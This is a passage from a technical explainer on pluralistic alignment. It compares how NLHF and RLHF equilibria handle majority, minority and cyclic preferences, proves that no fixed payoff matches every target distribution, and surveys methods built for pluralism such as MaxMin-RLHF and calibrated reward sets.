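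Distributional pluralism is easiest to measure on surveys. Sorensen and colleagues compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions with those of people in several countries, and nearly every model was further from the human distribution after alignment training than before. For the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the distance from American answers rose from 0.37 to 0.53, where zero is a perfect match. These results may not carry over to newer models or open-ended questions, because the models tested are old and a survey question has only a few possible answers.

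Newer studies use open-ended writing. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) compares generated book reviews with human ones. When asked to write as different personas, Gemini 2.5 covered 98% of the topics that human reviewers raised, while GPT-4 covered at most 63%. All the models did considerably worse on perspectives, which are the combinations of topics within a review. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) compares a model's outputs with individual human responses, without using such categories.

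A model can match a whole population well and still make large errors about groups within it. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, 80% of one group and 20% of an equally large second group choose an option. A model that swaps the two groups' percentages still matches the overall 50% exactly.

### The equilibrium against the three aims

Suppose a question has only two views, and 51% of people prefer the first. Two answers cannot form a cycle, so without a penalty both NLHF and RLHF give the majority view every time. The distributional target is to give the first view 51% of the time and the second 49%, so both methods are off by 49 percentage points.

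A KL penalty brings the policy closer to the target only if the reference policy is suitable. If the reference policy gives both views equally often, NLHF with τ = 0.25 produces them almost exactly 51% and 49% of the time. If it gives the majority view 80% of the time, NLHF with the same τ produces that view 81% of the time.

When preferences form a cycle, the equilibrium is a mixture, but its probabilities depend on the margins between rival answers, not on how many people favor each one. In the running example, the pairwise percentages limit the share of people who can have each answer as their favorite, but don't determine the exact shares. Everyone whose favorite is A prefers it to both B and C, so A's share cannot exceed its worst pairwise result, 45% against C. By the same reasoning, B is the favorite of at most 40% and C of at most 30%. Because the three shares must add up to 100%,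 A's is at least 30%, B's at least 25% and C's at least 15%.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible share of first choices | 30–45% | 25–40% | 15–30% |
| Equilibrium probability | 57% | 14% | 29% |

The equilibrium outputs A more often, and B less often, than any population with these preferences would choose them, so it fails the distributional aim here whatever the individual rankings are.

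It does no better on Overton pluralism, because a user who asks once sees only one draw from the mixture. If A, B and C are three views on a contested question, a user who asks three times has a 14% chance of seeing all of them, and one who asks five times has a 40% chance.

Suppose three equal groups have preferences that form a symmetric cycle among one-sided answers A, B and C, and everyone ranks a fourth answer, D, which describes all three views, second to their own favorite. Two thirds of people then prefer D to each of the others, so D is the Condorcet winner and NLHF gives it every time. Unpenalized RLHF also gives D if people compare all the pairs equally often. Both methods then achieve Overton pluralism with no variety between samples, and the cycle among the one-sided answers doesn't affect the output. This depends on people liking balanced answers, and Sorensen and colleagues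 warn that people's preference for assertive answers may work against it.

Steering a model toward a requested view depends mainly on who judges the answers. NLHF solves a separate game for each prompt, and the requested view is part of the prompt. If a prompt asks for the argument a devout Catholic would make and the general public judges the answers, the winner is the majority's idea of a Catholic argument. RLHF has the same problem, and the remedy for both is to collect judgments from people who hold the view.

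### Why no payoff matches every target

A developer might hope to fix the mismatch by changing the game's payoff. Shi and colleagues prove that this cannot work in general. Their theorem starts from a target policy that gives each of n answers a positive probability tᵢ. The payoff has to meet these conditions:

- When both players give the same answer, the payoff is a constant C.
- When they give different answers i and j, it is f(tᵢ/tⱼ), where f is a smooth function.
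- C and f do not depend on the target or on the number of answers.

No such payoff makes the target the game's only equilibrium for every possible target.

The condition is on ratios because comparisons provide information only about ratios. If Bradley–Terry holds and each answer's target probability t is proportional to exp(reward), the share of people who prefer answer i to answer j is tᵢ/(tᵢ + tⱼ), which depends only on tᵢ/tⱼ. The theorem therefore covers every smooth transformation of the preference share. With two views, the target would be the 51% to 49% split that the equilibrium misses.

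The proof uses the fact that if the target is the only equilibrium, it must earn the same payoff against every rival answer j. The quantity

C·tⱼ + Σ tᵢ · f(tᵢ/tⱼ), summed over all i other than j,

must then be the same for every j. It must also stay the same across rivals when a little probability moves between two other answers. Only functions of the form f(u) = k·log u + b + d/u allow this. With such a function, the part of the payoff that varies with j is

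−k·log tⱼ + (C − b + d(n − 1))·tⱼ

This can be constant for every target only if k = 0 and C − b + d(n − 1) = 0. The second equation holds for every n only if d = 0 and b = C. The payoff is then C whatever the players do, so every policy is an equilibrium, not just the target.

A solution exists if the payoff can depend on n, the number of possible answers. Shi and colleagues give the policy n − 1 when both players choose the same answer, and −tⱼ/tᵢ when the policy chooses answer i and its rival chooses answer j, where tᵢ and tⱼ are the target probabilities of those answers. The target policy then scores zero against every rival, and any other policy loses to some rival. But nobody knows how many answers a language model could give. Another of their solutions uses the target probabilities themselves, which a developer would rarely know.

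The theorem rules out only a guarantee for all targets. An equilibrium can still match a particular target, as it does when three equal groups form a symmetric cycle. The theorem also applies only to the payoff by itself, with no added terms. Under Bradley–Terry, a game with the log-odds payoff and an entropy bonus for each player does reach the target, for the same reason that the preference-matching objective described earlier does. However, the entropy bonus would bring back that method's problem with unreadable text.

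### The case for the equilibrium

Defenders of NLHF can reply that it was never meant to match a population. If a majority prefers one answer to every alternative, giving another answer means overruling that majority. The equilibrium never does this, and it never gives an answer from outside the Smith set. No other policy's answers are preferred to its answers more than half the time on average. While a cycle lasts, small changes in opinion produce small changes in the mixture of answers.

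NLHF also has a better worst-case guarantee on people's average satisfaction than RLHF without a penalty. The social choice survey by Halpern and colleagues reports a theorem by Gölz and colleagues on how much average satisfaction a policy can lose because comparisons don't show how strongly people feel. The theorem assumes that each person's satisfaction with an answer lies between 0 and 1, and that each person chooses between answers by a Bradley–Terry rule in which the largest possible gap in satisfaction gives odds of exp(η) to 1. It divides the best achievable average satisfaction by the average the policy achieves. When η is large, this ratio is at most about η/2 for NLHF, and no method that sees one comparison per person can guarantee a lower ratio. For RLHF without a penalty, the worst-case ratio is at least about η.

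The result still holds with a KL penalty if the comparison is with policies that stay equally close to the reference policy. It is a strong argument for NLHF as a cautious way to use limited data, but it has no bearing on the variety of answers, because the guarantee is the same when the equilibrium is a single answer.

### Minorities and answers by lot

Majority rule is easiest to defend when a group must make one decision, such as electing a president. A language model has millions of separate conversations, and it doesn't have to give the same view in all of them. Shi and colleagues, following Xiao and colleagues, consider it unwise to disregard a 49% minority completely. If a model always gives the majority view, people who are in the minority on many questions will rarely see their views in its answers.

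NLHF can even treat a minority worse than RLHF does. Suppose a model can argue for a policy, argue against it, or give a balanced account. 51% of people rank the answers for > balanced > against, and 49% rank them balanced > against > for. The argument in favor beats each of the others with 51%, so NLHF always gives it, although 49% of people rank it last. The balanced account has the highest average win rate, because everyone prefers it to the argument against. If people compare all pairs equally often, RLHF gives the balanced account, which everyone ranks first or second. Halpern and colleagues note in their survey that rules of this kind favor broadly acceptable answers, and that critics find such answers bland.

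Pairwise totals also don't measure how strongly people feel. An even split could mean that nobody cares or that two halves of the population are bitterly opposed. A developer who wants to avoid answers that some people hate needs to know which is the case, and can't learn this from one comparison per person.

When preferences form a cycle, the equilibrium is a lottery over answers. Lotteries are a fair way to allocate something indivisible among people with equal claims, such as the last place in a school. But an answer to a contested question can be divided, because a model can describe several views in one reply. The equilibrium also doesn't give equal claims equal chances. In the earlier example, A and B were each the favorite of 48% of people, but A got 92% of the output and B got 4%.

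Two people who ask whether to report a relative's tax fraud could get opposite advice, each stated with confidence, and neither would know that a lottery had decided it. Sorensen and colleagues cite evidence that models already give confident but inconsistent advice on such questions, and that this advice influences users' judgments.

The best defense of choosing a side by lot is that always taking the same side may be worse. A model that did so would push millions of people in one direction, while a lottery would spread its influence over several views. This is a good argument for a lottery over a model that always takes one side, but not over a balanced answer. Choosing by lot is much less troubling for stories and restaurant recommendations, where an answer usually has to commit to one idea.

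### Methods built for pluralism

Some methods aim at pluralism directly, without relying on cycles. *MaxMin-RLHF* protects the group that a policy serves worst. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) prove that a policy trained on a single reward falls short of what would be best for a group, and that the minimum shortfall grows as the group becomes smaller or its preferences more distinctive. In their experiment with movie reviews, most of the simulated raters wanted positive reviews and a minority wanted short ones. RLHF produced very positive reviews but did not account for length.

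One remedy is to learn a separate reward for each group and train the policy to maximize the average reward of whichever group has the lowest. To learn these rewards, the algorithm alternates between sorting the comparisons into groups and refitting each group's reward. The sorting is unreliable unless the data link several comparisons to the same person, because a single choice reveals little about which group that person belongs to.

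A group's size does not affect its protection. If two groups each get a reward of 1 from their own view and 0 from the other, the best policy presents each view half the time, whether the population splits 51 to 49 or 99 to 1. If a balanced answer gives both groups a reward of 0.6, the policy always presents that answer, because alternating between the views gives each group an average of only 0.5.

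Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, train a set of weighted reward models. The set is calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the weighted share of reward models that prefer the first equals the share of people who do. The developer then trains one policy per reward model and can use the policies for any of the three aims. Showing their answers side by side serves the Overton aim, letting the user pick a policy serves steering, and drawing a policy at random according to the weights serves the distributional aim. If people split 51 to 49 between two views, the random draw produces those views 51% and 49% of the time.

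A small set of reward models is enough. If the developer copied the preferences of k randomly chosen people, the average squared error would be at most 1/(4k), so 25 reward models would keep the typical error within 10 percentage points. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, but a practical procedure that adds one reward model at a time had a lower error than any single reward could.

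The method needs only the share of people on each side of a pair, not who made each judgment, so the reward models need not correspond to real groups. The two populations of twenty described at the start have identical pairwise percentages, so either one would be a perfectly calibrated set for the other. But drawing from the first gives B 40% of the time, compared with 25% for the second.

Population-proportional learning is meant to give each answer in proportion to the share of people who favor it. With more than two answers, pairwise totals only narrow those shares to the ranges in the table above. One simple rule makes each answer's probability proportional to its worst result against any rival. In the running example, this gives A 39%, B 35% and C 26%, all within the possible ranges. To find the actual shares, a developer has to ask each person for more than one comparison. If everyone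 compared B with both A and C, 40% of the first population would choose B twice, but only 25% of the second. According to Halpern and colleagues' survey, two comparisons per person are enough to recover the mix of preferences in a population under fairly mild conditions, but one is not.

Steering avoids aggregation by letting the user choose a view. The user can state it, or the system can infer it from a few of the user's past choices. Inferring it requires training data that track individuals. Halpern and colleagues warn in their survey that personalization can narrow what people read and reinforce what they already think.

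The table compares what each method gives when two views are split 51 to 49, without a KL penalty.

| Method | Answers | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF or NLHF | The majority view every time | Comparisons from anyone |
| MaxMin-RLHF | Each view half the time, if both groups care equally | Comparisons linked to people or groups |
| Calibrated rewards, drawn by weight | 51% and 49% | The share of people on each side of a pair |
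| Population-proportional learning | 51% and 49% | The same for two views; several comparisons per person for more |
| Steering | The view that the user asks for | The user's view, and evidence of what its holders think |

Reward maximization can also produce Overton pluralism if the reward measures it. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, reward a model for each reference view that its answer covers and for not repeating itself. The coverage score of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 16.6 to 46.7, while asking the original model for several views gave 27.2. The training data need a list of views for each prompt, and a view missing from the list earns no reward. In this study, a language model wrote the lists and people reviewed them.

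### Questions with a right answer

Pluralism is a mistake when a question has one right answer. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer *correct* if someone can verify it conclusively or if the overwhelming majority of people from different backgrounds would agree with it. An answer is *reasonable* if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant share of people would accept it. Only reasonable answers belong in the Overton window. The two criteria in each definition can conflict, because many people may accept a claim that the evidence refutes. A model that presented such a claim as one side of a debate would create false balance.

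The NLHF equilibrium leaves out minority answers, which can be an advantage on factual questions. If 70% of raters know the right answer and 30% share a misconception, a distributional model repeats the misconception 30% of the time, while NLHF always gives the right answer. But if 60% of raters share the misconception, NLHF always repeats it, so having raters who check the facts matters more here than the choice of objective.

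Variety is useful when many answers are good, as with names, stories and gift ideas. A distributional model is useful for simulating a survey. Sorensen and colleagues note that randomness is undesirable where a model's behavior must be tightly controlled, as in customer support.

Many questions combine facts with values. Whether a city should make streets car-free depends on how the change would affect traffic and on how people weigh the benefits against the inconvenience. When a model samples from a mixture of whole answers, both parts vary together, so two users may get different accounts of the traffic as well as different opinions. An Overton-pluralistic answer can state the facts once and then explain why people who accept them still disagree.
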